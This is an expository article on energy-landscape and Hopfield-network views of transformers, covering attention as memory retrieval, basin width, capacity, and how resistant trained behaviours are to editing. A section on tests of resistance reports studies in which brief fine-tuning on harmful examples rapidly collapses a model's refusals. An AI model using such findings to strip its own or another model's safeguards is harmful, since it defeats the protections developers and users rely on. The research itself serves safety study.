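# Energy landscape views of transformers and the stability of trained behaviours

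## Energy, basins and what it means for a behaviour to resist editing

Energy landscape views of transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, use a picture from physics in which a ball rolls downhill until it comes to rest in a valley. Each valley stands for a memory or an answer, and the slopes around it stand for the starting points that lead there. The picture comes from the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory. It is relevant to transformers because one step of attention, the operation that moves information between words, has the same formula as one step of recall in a modern descendant of the Hopfield network.

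Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests or to answer in a certain style, and later training sometimes removes the behaviour. Here, "editing" means any deliberate change to a trained behaviour, whether by further training or by changing the model's parameters directly. If learned behaviours sit in valleys of a landscape, those in wide valleys should be harder to edit. Whether this follows depends on which landscape is meant, because researchers use the word for three different things.

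### Transformers and how people change them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the next stage as a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The vector the model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back in. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

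An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies hidden states by learned matrices to produce a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can attend to. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head uses these numbers to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last block, a final matrix converts the hidden state into logits, one score for every possible next token. The learned numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed while the model generates text.

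Pre-training sets the weights by running the model on a very large body of general text and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on example responses. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) defines the SFT loss, the number that training reduces, as the cross-entropy between the model's logits and the correct answers.

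Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that freezes each pre-trained matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension, or rank, is 8, then $B$ and $A$ together hold about 65,000 numbers against nearly 17 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, whereas *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA as an addition to every linear layer. On GPT-3, where the full rank can be as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried. So a change confined to very few directions can alter what a large model does, which is a first reason to be wary of judging an edit by how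 many numbers it trains.

### Hopfield's network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network of $N$ units, each either on or off. The algebra is simplest if on is $+1$ and off is $-1$, as in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026). A symmetric weight $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ connects units $i$ and $j$, and no unit connects to itself. Units update one at a time, in random order. Unit $i$ adds up its input $h_i=\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j$, where $s_j$ is the current value of unit $j$, and takes the sign of $h_i$ as its new value.

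A stored pattern is a vector that a memory model is built to recover from a partial or noisy cue. Hopfield stored several patterns by adding up their contributions to the weight between each pair of units. Each pattern raises the weight by one if the two units have the same value in that pattern and lowers it by one if they differ.

The energy of a state $s$ is

$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

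An energy function assigns a number to every state of a system, and the system's dynamics never raise it. In this network, the weights are symmetric, so all the energy terms that involve unit $i$ collect into $-s_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the unit's input. If the unit already agrees with the sign of its input, it stays the same. If it disagrees, flipping it takes that term from $+|h_i|$ to $-|h_i|$, and the energy drops by $2|h_i|$. There are finitely many states, so the flipping has to stop. Dehghani notes that the proof needs symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates (if all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever), and that it guarantees only a local minimum of the energy, which may not be the intended pattern.

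The state basin of a resting state is the set of starting states that move toward it while the weights stay fixed. An example with eight units and two stored patterns shows one at work:

- Pattern A: + + + + − − − −
- Pattern B: + − + − + − + −

Corrupting the first unit of A gives − + + + − − − −. The other seven units all match A, so A contributes $+7$ to the first unit's input. Of those seven, three match B and four do not, so B contributes $-1$. The total is $+6$, so the first unit flips back to $+$ and the energy falls from $-12$ to $-24$. Every other unit already has the same sign as its input, so the network has recovered A and stops changing.

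A network that starts at + − + − − − − − is two flips from both A and B. Four units have the opposite sign to their inputs. If unit 2 or 4 updates first, the network ends at A; if unit 5 or 7 does, it ends at B. A basin therefore depends on the update rule as well as the pattern. Dehghani makes this point in general form.

B's contribution of $-1$ in this example is crosstalk, the disturbance that other memories cause during the recall of one. With $p$ random patterns, the wanted signal has size about $N$ and the crosstalk about $\sqrt{pN}$, so recall depends on the number of patterns per unit. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half drifted to a state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest ended up in quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated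 it as $0.138N$, usually rounded to 0.14 patterns per unit, in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985). Just below the limit, the network recalls a pattern with about 1.5% of its units wrong. Above it, the resting states that resemble stored patterns disappear.

The figure applies to large networks that store random patterns with this rule and update without noise. It also allows small errors in recall. For recall with no wrong units, Amit and colleagues confirm a stricter limit of $N/(2\ln N)$. With 10,000 units, that is about 540 patterns instead of 1,380.

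Hopfield also measured how wide the basins were. In a network of 30 units storing five patterns, a cue with up to five changed units led to the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With twelve changed units, the rate fell to 20%. Similar memories were harder to keep separate. Among eight patterns stored in 100 units, two that differed in only ten places often fused into one.

The same paper contains what amount to the first editing experiments. They show that a network can tolerate crude changes to all its weights but still lose memories when it learns new ones. When Hopfield replaced every weight by its sign, a network of 100 units holding nine patterns made about as many errors as an unaltered network holding twelve. But with 500 patterns in 100 units, no stored pattern was stable. When he capped the weights at $\pm 3$, so that further increments had no effect, only the recent patterns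 survived.

### Three landscapes

In the first landscape, each point is a hidden state, and the state moves as the model runs with its weights fixed. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) uses "energy" only for this case, where one takes the gradient with respect to the states, and "loss" for training, where one takes it with respect to the parameters. A Hopfield network keeps updating until its state stops changing, but a transformer with ten layers produces its output after ten steps, whether or not its state has settled. It is therefore not obvious that an ordinary transformer has state basins.

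The second landscape concerns interference inside a weight matrix. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports work suggesting that transformers store associations in their weight matrices as sums of outer products. An outer-product memory holds pairs of a key $k_i$ (a representation of "France", say) and an answer $v_i$ ("Paris") in one matrix:

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad W k_j = v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j).$$

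The second formula gives the output for key $j$, which is the right answer plus every other answer weighted in proportion to how much its key overlaps with key $j$. The extra terms are crosstalk again. But recall here is a single multiplication, without descending an energy surface, so "landscape" describes it only loosely.

The third landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. Each point is a complete model, and training moves the weights from one point to another. A weight basin is the region around a trained model's weights within which a measured behaviour stays nearly unchanged.

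In Hopfield's network the first two are closely tied, since the same sum of patterns produces both the crosstalk and the energy. The third plays no part there, because Hopfield set the weights with a formula. In a transformer, the weights come from training on a loss, and any basins in the state space are a by-product. A wide basin in one landscape does not by definition imply a wide basin in another.

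Two systems can have identical state basins even though one survives a much larger change to its weights, so knowing the basins doesn't help predict which one survives an edit. A simple example is a system with a single number $x$ as its state and a single weight $w$, where $x$ becomes $\tanh(wx)$ at every step. For any $w$ above 1, every positive start moves to one resting state and every negative start to its mirror image, so each state basin is half the line. At $w=1.01$, lowering the weight by 0.02 destroys both resting states, and every start then runs to zero. At $w=3$ the state basins are the same half-lines, but the weight can fall by almost 2 before the two resting states disappear.

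Real networks can also be equally robust to changes in their input but differ in how robust they are to changes in their weights. Input changes are the closest well-studied analogue of changes to the hidden state. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) reports a small experiment with three MLPs of different sizes, trained to be equally robust to input changes. The larger networks were more robust when their weights were then moved in the direction that raises the loss.

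Two papers partly link a model's stability under weight changes to its stability under input changes. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) starts from an inequality in which the sharpness of the loss around the trained weights limits how strongly the output reacts to the input. The limit also depends on the size of the first layer's weights divided by the size of the input, which loosens it, and the paper derives better bounds. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that, for a given input, any change to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has the same effect as some change to the input. A model that is fragile to the first is therefore fragile to the second. This seems right, but the equivalent input change is an arbitrary vector, while someone typing a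 prompt can only swap whole tokens. The argument also leaves open what happens when the change is in a deeper layer.

The measured width, or flatness, of a weight basin can change when one rewrites a network's weights without changing its outputs. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) discusses this problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The choices $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ compute the same thing, but an error of 0.1 in $b$ shifts the output by 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. Widths measured as raw distances are therefore comparable only between models whose weights are on similar scales.

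The central question for anyone who hopes to infer stability from an energy function is whether the landscapes nonetheless correspond closely enough in trained transformers for one to predict another.

### Four tests of resistance

A behaviour's resistance to editing is how much of a given kind of change the model can undergo before the behaviour falls below an agreed level on an agreed measure. Researchers use at least four kinds of change.

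The simplest test adds a random number to every weight and raises the noise level until the behaviour fails. The second is later training on unrelated, harmless data, and losing the behaviour this way is called wash-out. The third is later training against the behaviour, for example on responses that comply with requests the model used to refuse. The fourth is a targeted weight edit, a change to particular matrices computed to alter one specific output.

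A behaviour's resistance to random noise, to targeted edits and to further training will probably differ. Consider a single matrix that takes keys of 4,096 dimensions as input. Random noise spreads over all of those dimensions, so only a small part of it acts on any one key, while a targeted edit can put its whole size into the direction of that key. For equal total size (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), the targeted edit changes the output for that key about $\sqrt{4096}=64$ times as much. A stored fact can therefore survive a good deal of noise and still be changed by a small targeted edit. Training falls somewhere between, depending on how far its data push the weights along the directions that the old behaviour uses.

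Chen and colleagues ran versions of the first three tests on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling the changes to equal length. Random noise left benchmark scores the same up to a certain distance. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Ten steps of training on harmful examples made refusals collapse quickly, while scores in mathematics and coding stayed intact. A model's resistance therefore depends on the behaviour being measured, even under one test, because the harmful examples were close to the worst possible direction for refusals and close to a random one for mathematics.

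In earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found that one training pass over Alpaca raised an aligned chat model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%, though nobody had selected the data to cause harm. Five passes over ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

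## How attention carries out one step of memory retrieval

Hopfield's 1982 network holds only about 0.14 patterns per unit, because crosstalk grows with the number of memories. Researchers raised this limit by making the energy respond more sharply to a close match, and later replaced the on/off units with real-valued ones. The update that lowers the resulting energy is the softmax average that an attention head computes.

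### Sharper energies hold more patterns

Apart from a constant and a scale factor, Hopfield's energy is minus the sum of the squared similarities between the current state and each stored pattern. In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a general function $F$:

$$E(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{P}F(x_i^{\top}s),$$

where $s$ is the state of $N$ units, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_1,\dots,x_P$ are the stored patterns. When $F$ grows faster than a square, the model is called a dense associative memory.

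Suppose a network of 100 units is exactly in one of its stored patterns. Its similarity to that pattern is 100, and its similarity to an unrelated random pattern is typically about 10. Squaring these similarities gives terms of 10,000 and about 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns together contribute as much as the correct one. If the similarities are raised to the fourth power instead, about ten thousand unrelated patterns are needed to match the correct one.

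Dehghani makes this precise by flipping a single unit. With $F(z)=z^n$, the flip costs about $2nN^{n-1}$ in the wanted pattern's term. The crosstalk from $P$ random patterns has a standard deviation of about $2n\sqrt{P\,(2n-3)!!\,N^{n-1}}$, where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. The signal therefore keeps pace with the crosstalk as long as $P$ grows no faster than $N^{n-1}$. For recall with no wrong units, the limit is about

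$$P\approx\frac{N^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}.$$

For 100 units, this formula gives 11 patterns with squares, about 360 with cubes and about 7,200 with fourth powers.

High capacity doesn't imply wide basins. Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, calculated the average landscape around one memory in a large network of random patterns. They describe the state by its overlap $m$ with the memory, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when half the units are wrong, and they measure the load as $\alpha=P/N^{n-1}$. For powers above two, the state with zero overlap is a resting state at every load, so a poor enough cue never reaches the memory. The edge of the memory's basin is a solution of

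$$m=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m^{\,n-1}}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function of probability theory. At $\alpha=0.1$, solving this puts the edge at an overlap of about 0.42 for $n=3$, 0.68 for $n=4$ and 0.95 for $n=10$. In other words, the network can repair a cue with up to 29%, 16% and just under 3% of its units wrong. The resting state itself moves closer to the exact pattern as $n$ rises, so recall becomes more accurate for the cues that still succeed.

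However, the same $\alpha$ means far more patterns at a higher power. A network of 1,000 units at $\alpha=0.1$ holds 100,000 patterns if $n=3$. Storing the same 100,000 patterns with $n=4$ moves the edge of each basin out from an overlap of 0.42 to about 0.11. So the basins at a higher power and the same $\alpha$ are narrow because the network stores more patterns, and raising the power can widen them if the number of patterns stays the same.

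These estimates are rough because the calculation treats crosstalk as independent noise. For the quadratic network, the same equation gives a memory state at loads up to 0.64, far above the limit of 0.138 that Amit and colleagues found with a fuller method.

In 2017 Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential for $F$, which lets the network store about $2^{N/2}$ random patterns as resting states. But at that load, the radius within which a pattern attracts other states shrinks to zero, as *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) notes.

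### The log-sum-exp energy and its update

Ramsauer and colleagues wanted a memory that could be a layer in a trained network, which requires states that vary smoothly. They let the state $\xi$ and the patterns $x_i$ be any vectors of $d$ real numbers, took the logarithm of the exponential sum and added a quadratic term:

$$E(\xi)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{P}\exp(\beta\,x_i^{\top}\xi)+\tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}\xi+C.$$

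Here $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which multiplies every similarity. "Log-sum-exp" means the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. When $\beta$ is large, the first term is close to minus the largest similarity, so the best match dominates. The quadratic term stops the state from lowering its energy by growing without limit, which is impossible for on/off units because their values are bounded.

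If all the patterns have the same length, the energy is also, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x_i-\xi\rVert^2\right).$$

Each pattern contributes a bell curve of width $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, and taking the negative logarithm of their sum turns the peaks into wells. With just two patterns, the wells are separate only if the patterns are more than $2/\sqrt{\beta}$ apart.

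The derivation of the update rule starts by differentiating the log-sum-exp with respect to $\xi$. This gives $\sum_i a_i x_i$, the average of the patterns weighted by the softmax weights $a_i=\exp(\beta x_i^{\top}\xi)/\sum_j\exp(\beta x_j^{\top}\xi)$.

Second, log-sum-exp is convex, meaning that it curves upwards and never goes below its tangent. With the minus sign in front, it never goes above its tangent. Replacing it by the tangent at the current state $\xi$ therefore gives an upper bound on the energy at any other state $\eta$:

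$$E(\eta)\le -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i\exp(\beta x_i^{\top}\xi)-(\eta-\xi)^{\top}\sum_i a_i x_i+\tfrac12\,\eta^{\top}\eta+C.$$

Third, choose the $\eta$ that makes this bound smallest. The derivative of the right-hand side is $\eta-\sum_i a_i x_i$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\sum_i a_i x_i=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the patterns. The bound equals the true energy at $\eta=\xi$, and the new state minimises the bound, so the energy can't rise.

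The same update is a step of gradient descent with a step size of exactly one. Villatoro (2026), in *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics*, proves that each step lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance the state moves, for every $\beta$ and every set of patterns. Gradient descent ordinarily needs smaller steps on a more sharply curved surface, but here all the sharp curvature is downward, so it can only make the drop larger.

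### From the update to attention

Let the state be the current token's query $q$, and let the patterns be the keys of the tokens in its context. Write $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the learned matrices that produce them. Stack the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$, so that $K=X^{\top}$, and set $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Written as a row, the update becomes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)K.$$

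Softmax attention has the same formula, with the matrix of values $V$ in place of the final $K$. If the values are the keys, one attention step is exactly one retrieval step. Ramsauer and colleagues cover other values by multiplying the retrieved average of keys by a further matrix $W_V$, which works when the values are a linear function of the keys. A transformer usually computes its values directly from the hidden states, using a separate matrix. The softmax weights are still those of the retrieval step, but the output is a weighted average of values, which need not be near the keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the exact match to a single attention head whose projection matrices are all the identity.

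The point that moves on this energy landscape is a query, not the whole hidden state. An attention head with $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$ takes only one step from that query.

### A retrieval by hand

Suppose the stored patterns are the two-dimensional vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the cue is $(0.6,0.4)$. The cue's similarities to the patterns are 0.6, 0.4 and $-0.6$.

At $\beta=10$, the softmax receives 6, 4 and $-6$ and returns weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.000005. The new state is the average of the patterns with these weights, about $(0.88,0.12)$. At $\beta=1$, the softmax receives the similarities unchanged and returns 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14. The first and third patterns now partly cancel, so the new state is $(0.33,0.39)$. Repeating the update gives:

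| Step | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 1 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.33, 0.39) |
| 2 | (0.9995, 0.0005) | (0.19, 0.41) |
| 3 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.11, 0.43) |
| Resting state | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0, 0.44) |

So the same cue and memories lead to the first pattern at one temperature and to a blend of all three at another. At $\beta=1$, every cue ends at the blend, even one identical to a stored pattern.

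Retrieval at $\beta=10$ is very accurate but not exact, because the softmax never gives a pattern zero weight. Santos and colleagues study alternatives to the softmax that can assign zero weight. One of them, sparsemax, returns the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores. With scores of 6, 4 and $-6$, sparsemax puts all the weight on the first pattern, so one step retrieves that pattern exactly.

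### One pattern, a few patterns or all of them

Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of resting state. A pattern that is well separated from the others has a resting state close to it. Several patterns that resemble each other but not the rest share a resting state near their average, called a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, a single resting state near the average of all the patterns attracts every query.

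The table shows a single pattern at $\beta=10$ and a global blend at $\beta=1$. Adding a fourth pattern, $(0.98,0.20)$, very close to the first, produces a shared state. At $\beta=10$ the wells of these two patterns merge, and a cue placed exactly on $(1,0)$ drifts to about $(0.99,0.10)$, halfway between them. The retrieved state can then show that the cue belongs to this pair, but not which of the two patterns it matched.

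The global blend is guaranteed to be the only resting state if $\beta\,m_{\max}^2<1$, where $m_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any pattern to the average of all patterns. In the three-pattern example, this condition holds for $\beta$ below 0.9. Villatoro's bound, which uses the largest singular value of $X$ instead, extends this range to $\beta$ below 1.

*A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks* (2026) notes that at $\beta=0$, all the weights are equal and the exact average of the patterns is the only resting state. As $\beta$ rises, a resting state stays stable as long as $\beta$ times the variance of the patterns is below 1. This variance is weighted by the softmax weights at that state and measured along the direction in which the patterns spread the most.

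In the three-pattern example, the blend satisfies this condition at every $\beta$. It moves from $(0,0.33)$ at $\beta=0$ to $(0,0.44)$ at $\beta=1$ and $(0,0.65)$ at $\beta=2$, and at larger $\beta$ it lies almost on the second pattern. The first and third patterns gain their own resting states only between $\beta=2$ and $\beta=3$. At $\beta=2$, a cue placed exactly on $(1,0)$ still drifts to the blend, while at $\beta=3$ it stops near $(0.92,0.07)$. The difference between a blend and a single pattern is therefore partly one of degree, but a particular memory can gain or lose its basin abruptly as $\beta$ changes.

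Ramsauer and colleagues also looked for the three kinds in trained BERT models, an early family of transformers. For each head, they counted how many of the largest softmax weights it took to add up to 0.90. In the lower layers, many heads typically needed more than half of the tokens. In the middle layers, heads often needed either between one in eight and half, or fewer than one in 32. In the last layers, most needed between one in 32 and one in eight.

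They interpret these counts as kinds of resting state. This interpretation seems too strong, because a head takes only one step, and a broad average after one step may not last. In the example at $\beta=10$, the cue $(0.52,0.48)$ first gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, which looks like a blend, but further steps move the state to the first pattern. The counts still measure how broadly each head averages.

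### What sets the size of a basin

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates always bring the energy down to its value at some stationary point, where the slope is zero. That point can be a minimum or a saddle, which is a pass between two valleys. Villatoro strengthens this by showing that the state itself always settles on a single stationary point.

Which point it reaches depends on the separation of the patterns. The separation of pattern $i$ is how much more similar it is to itself than to its closest rival:

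$$\Delta_i=x_i^{\top}x_i-\max_{j\neq i}x_i^{\top}x_j.$$

Let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a ball of radius $1/(\beta PM)$ around pattern $i$ contains exactly one resting state, and that every cue in the ball converges to it, provided that

$$\Delta_i\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\beta P}+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(2(P-1)P\beta M^2\big).$$

All three patterns in the example have a separation of 1. At $\beta=10$ the condition requires a separation of 0.55, so the theorem applies. At $\beta=3$ it requires 1.42, so the theorem does not cover this case, even though the first pattern already has a resting state nearby.

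The ball is also very small. At $\beta=10$ its radius is 0.033, yet the cue $(0.6,0.4)$ reaches the first pattern from a distance of 0.57. The radius shrinks as $\beta$ grows, although a higher $\beta$ makes the patterns easier to tell apart. This comes from the method of proof, and $1/(\beta PM)$ does not measure the width of the basin.

A more informative estimate comes from another inequality in the same proof. Each update brings the state closer to the resting state if its distance from the pattern is less than

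$$\frac{1}{2M}\left[\Delta_i-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(2(P-1)P\beta M^2\big)\right],$$

as long as the resting state is also within that distance and the path stays in the region. This gives 0.26 for the example at $\beta=10$. Greater separation widens the region in direct proportion. More patterns narrow it only logarithmically, unless a new one is a closer rival and lowers $\Delta_i$ itself. A higher $\beta$ helps, but only up to a limit of $\Delta_i/(2M)$, which is 0.5 here.

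Lengthening all the patterns increases $M$, which by itself would narrow the region because $M$ is in the denominator, but it also increases the separation. Doubling every pattern and the cue has the same effect on the softmax weights as multiplying $\beta$ by four. A separation value is therefore hard to interpret without the pattern length and $\beta$.

The theorem about retrieval in one step has a similar condition. After one update, the remaining distance to the resting state is at most the original distance times

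$$2\beta P(P-1)M^2\exp\!\big(-\beta(\Delta_i-2rM)\big),$$

where $r$ is the distance from the pattern to the cue or to the resting state, whichever is larger. For a cue 0.1 from the first pattern at $\beta=10$, the factor is about 0.04, so a single step removes at least 96% of the error. For the cue $(0.6,0.4)$, the factor is over 400 and guarantees nothing. The actual first step takes that cue from 0.57 to 0.17 from the pattern, and the second takes it to within 0.001. Retrieval in one step is thus a property of well-separated patterns and good cues, and the identity with attention does not supply either.

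### How many patterns fit

The same authors prove that the number of patterns with basins of their own can grow exponentially with the dimension. They count a pattern as stored if a sphere around it contains a single resting state that attracts the whole sphere, and if none of these spheres overlap. For random patterns of length $\kappa\sqrt{d-1}$, where $\kappa$ sets the scale, the number stored is at least

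$$P\ge\sqrt{\delta}\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The base $c$ depends on $\beta$, $\kappa$, $d$ and $\delta$, and it must be large enough to satisfy a further condition.

In the paper's example with $d=20$, $\beta=1$, $\kappa=3$ and $\delta=0.001$, $c$ is about 3.15, and the formula guarantees storage of only about seven patterns. With 100 dimensions and the other settings unchanged, it guarantees roughly 45 billion. However, those patterns are about 30 units long, and $\beta=1$ is ten times the value that attention uses for keys of 100 dimensions. With $\beta=0.1$ and patterns about 10 units long, $c$ falls to 1.10, below the theorem's minimum of 1.18, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

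A guarantee covers the worst case that the proof allows, and typical capacity can be much higher. Sumedha and Singh calculated it for a version of the log-sum-exp energy with on/off units and an extra quadratic term. For $P=e^{\alpha N}$ random patterns, they found that recall of a typical pattern is free of errors up to

$$\alpha_c=\beta\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\right)\quad\text{for }\beta\le 1,$$

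after which $\alpha_c$ stays at one half. With 100 units and $\beta=0.1$, this gives about 13,000 patterns, though the formula is strictly for very large networks. It matches a threshold that earlier work derived for continuous states. But it tells us nothing about how far a cue can be from its pattern. Sumedha and Singh point out that their calculation needs continuous units to estimate basins for this energy, so their result on shrinking basins applies to the polynomial networks and not directly to attention.

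Random patterns are also easier to retrieve than the keys in a real prompt, which come from related words and are probably correlated. Villatoro tested the effect of correlation. With four patterns in 64 dimensions, a correlation setting of 0.3 and $\beta=0.15$, a separation condition similar to the one above certified none of the patterns, but the network retrieved all four. With 32 patterns in 16 dimensions and a setting of 0.6, the network retrieved only 31% of the patterns in the worst of three runs, even at the highest $\beta$ tested. Conditions of this kind therefore stop holding well before retrieval fails, but strong correlation eventually makes retrieval fail too.

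### Energy cells

Villatoro defines part of a basin by its energy, without using separation. If the valley around a resting state were filled with water, the flooded region would be an energy cell as long as it contained no other stationary point. The escape energy is the highest water level for which this holds, usually the height of the lowest pass out of the valley.

Villatoro proves that an attention update starting inside a cell stays there. This needs proof because the update is a jump, which could cross a ridge that a continuous descent could not. The proof uses the upper bound on the energy from which the update rule was derived. Along the straight line from the old state to the new one, this bound never exceeds the starting energy, so the true energy doesn't either. Leaving the cell would require climbing to its rim, so the line stays inside. Repeated updates must settle on a stationary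 point, and the only one in the cell is its bottom.

The theorem covers any step between 0 and 2 times as long as the attention update, with no condition on $\beta$ or on the patterns. It also applies to the example that the distance bounds did not cover. Without the constant $C$, the energy at $\beta=10$ is $-0.50$ at the first pattern's resting state and $-0.32$ at the pass near $(0.5,0.5)$ that leads toward the second pattern. The cue $(0.6,0.4)$ is on the first pattern's side, and its energy of $-0.35$ is below that of the pass, so it is in the first pattern's cell and the theorem guarantees that the first pattern is retrieved.

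Using three patterns in two dimensions, Villatoro compared where each of 90,601 starting points on a grid ended under continuous descent and under repeated jumps. The two endpoints differed for about ten points with the attention update, and for 13.5% of points with steps 1.9 times as long. None of the 12,727 disagreements across the four step lengths tested came from a point that started inside an energy cell.

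The main practical difficulty is finding the escape energy. In two dimensions one can search for all the passes, but this becomes hard with thousands of keys in 100 dimensions. Villatoro gives an explicit lower bound for well-separated patterns, but using it reintroduces the separation condition. The theorem also covers only changes to the step with the patterns held fixed, whereas changing a model's weights would change the patterns.

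### The basins belong to the prompt

In ordinary self-attention, the stored patterns are keys that the head computes from the current context, so they differ between a prompt about France and one about Peru. The theorems on capacity and separation therefore describe how well a head can tell apart the tokens in its context. They don't cover how stable a fact learned in training is, or whether the model will still refuse a dangerous request after fine-tuning.

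Training shapes these basins indirectly, because the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the queries and keys lie. For example, halving $W_Q$ has the same effect on the softmax weights as halving $\beta$, and could weaken retrieval in every prompt. But as in the earlier $\tanh$ example, the width of a basin does not measure how large a change to these matrices it would survive.

Ramsauer and colleagues also propose a layer whose stored patterns are learned and stay the same for every input. Training would fix this layer's basins, so one could ask whether a wide basin protects a learned pattern from later training. The attention layers of a standard language model have no such fixed patterns.

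## Whether a whole transformer has an energy function, and the basins measured in trained models

An attention head exactly matches the formula for memory retrieval only if its stored patterns stay fixed and its values are the same as its keys. Neither condition holds in a working language model, which also contains MLPs and dozens of different layers, so no one knows how to write down an energy function for an ordinary transformer from its weights. The transformer may still have basins, and several research groups report measuring them.

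### What an ordinary transformer lacks

Each part of a transformer block adds an update $g(h)$ to the hidden state $h$. If the update follows the slope of an energy, $g$ is minus the gradient of that energy, so its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial g_i/\partial h_j$, must be symmetric, because the order of second derivatives does not matter. An update that moves the point $(x,y)$ a tiny step in the direction $(-y,x)$ fails this test. It carries the point around a circle, and an energy that decreased all the way around could not return to its starting value.

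In a single attention head with the context held fixed, moving $h$ in the direction $W_Q^{\top}k_j$ raises the score of token $j$. When the head attends to token $j$, it adds $W_O v_j$ to $h$, where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The Jacobian is symmetric if these two directions agree for every token, which happens when $W_O W_V = W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Training learns the four matrices separately, so nothing makes the two products equal.

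When all the tokens move at once, the test also requires the effect of token B on A's update to mirror the effect of A on B's. But $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is generally not symmetric, so A's query can match B's key while B's query doesn't match A's key. Causal masking stops a token from attending to later ones, so earlier tokens affect the updates of later tokens but not the reverse. One part of the Jacobian is therefore zero while its mirror image is not, and no choice of weights can make the two parts match without switching off attention between tokens.

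A transformer also adds the retrieved average to the state, whereas a Hopfield update replaces the state with it. This amounts to dropping the quadratic term from the log-sum-exp energy, which leaves the energy with no lowest point. In the earlier example with patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the cue $(0.6,0.4)$ and $\beta=10$, adding the average gives $(1.48,0.52)$ after one step and about $(10.5,0.52)$ after ten. The state keeps growing in length as its direction approaches that of the first pattern.

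Normalisation reduces the problem by rescaling the state before each attention layer and MLP, so mainly the state's direction matters. But it also changes the gradient, because differentiating through the rescaling produces an extra factor that the ordinary update leaves out.

An MLP's Jacobian is symmetric if its second matrix is the transpose of its first, but training again learns the two separately. Multiple heads don't rule out an energy function, since their energies would add up, but the lowest point of the sum may be far from every pattern the individual heads store.

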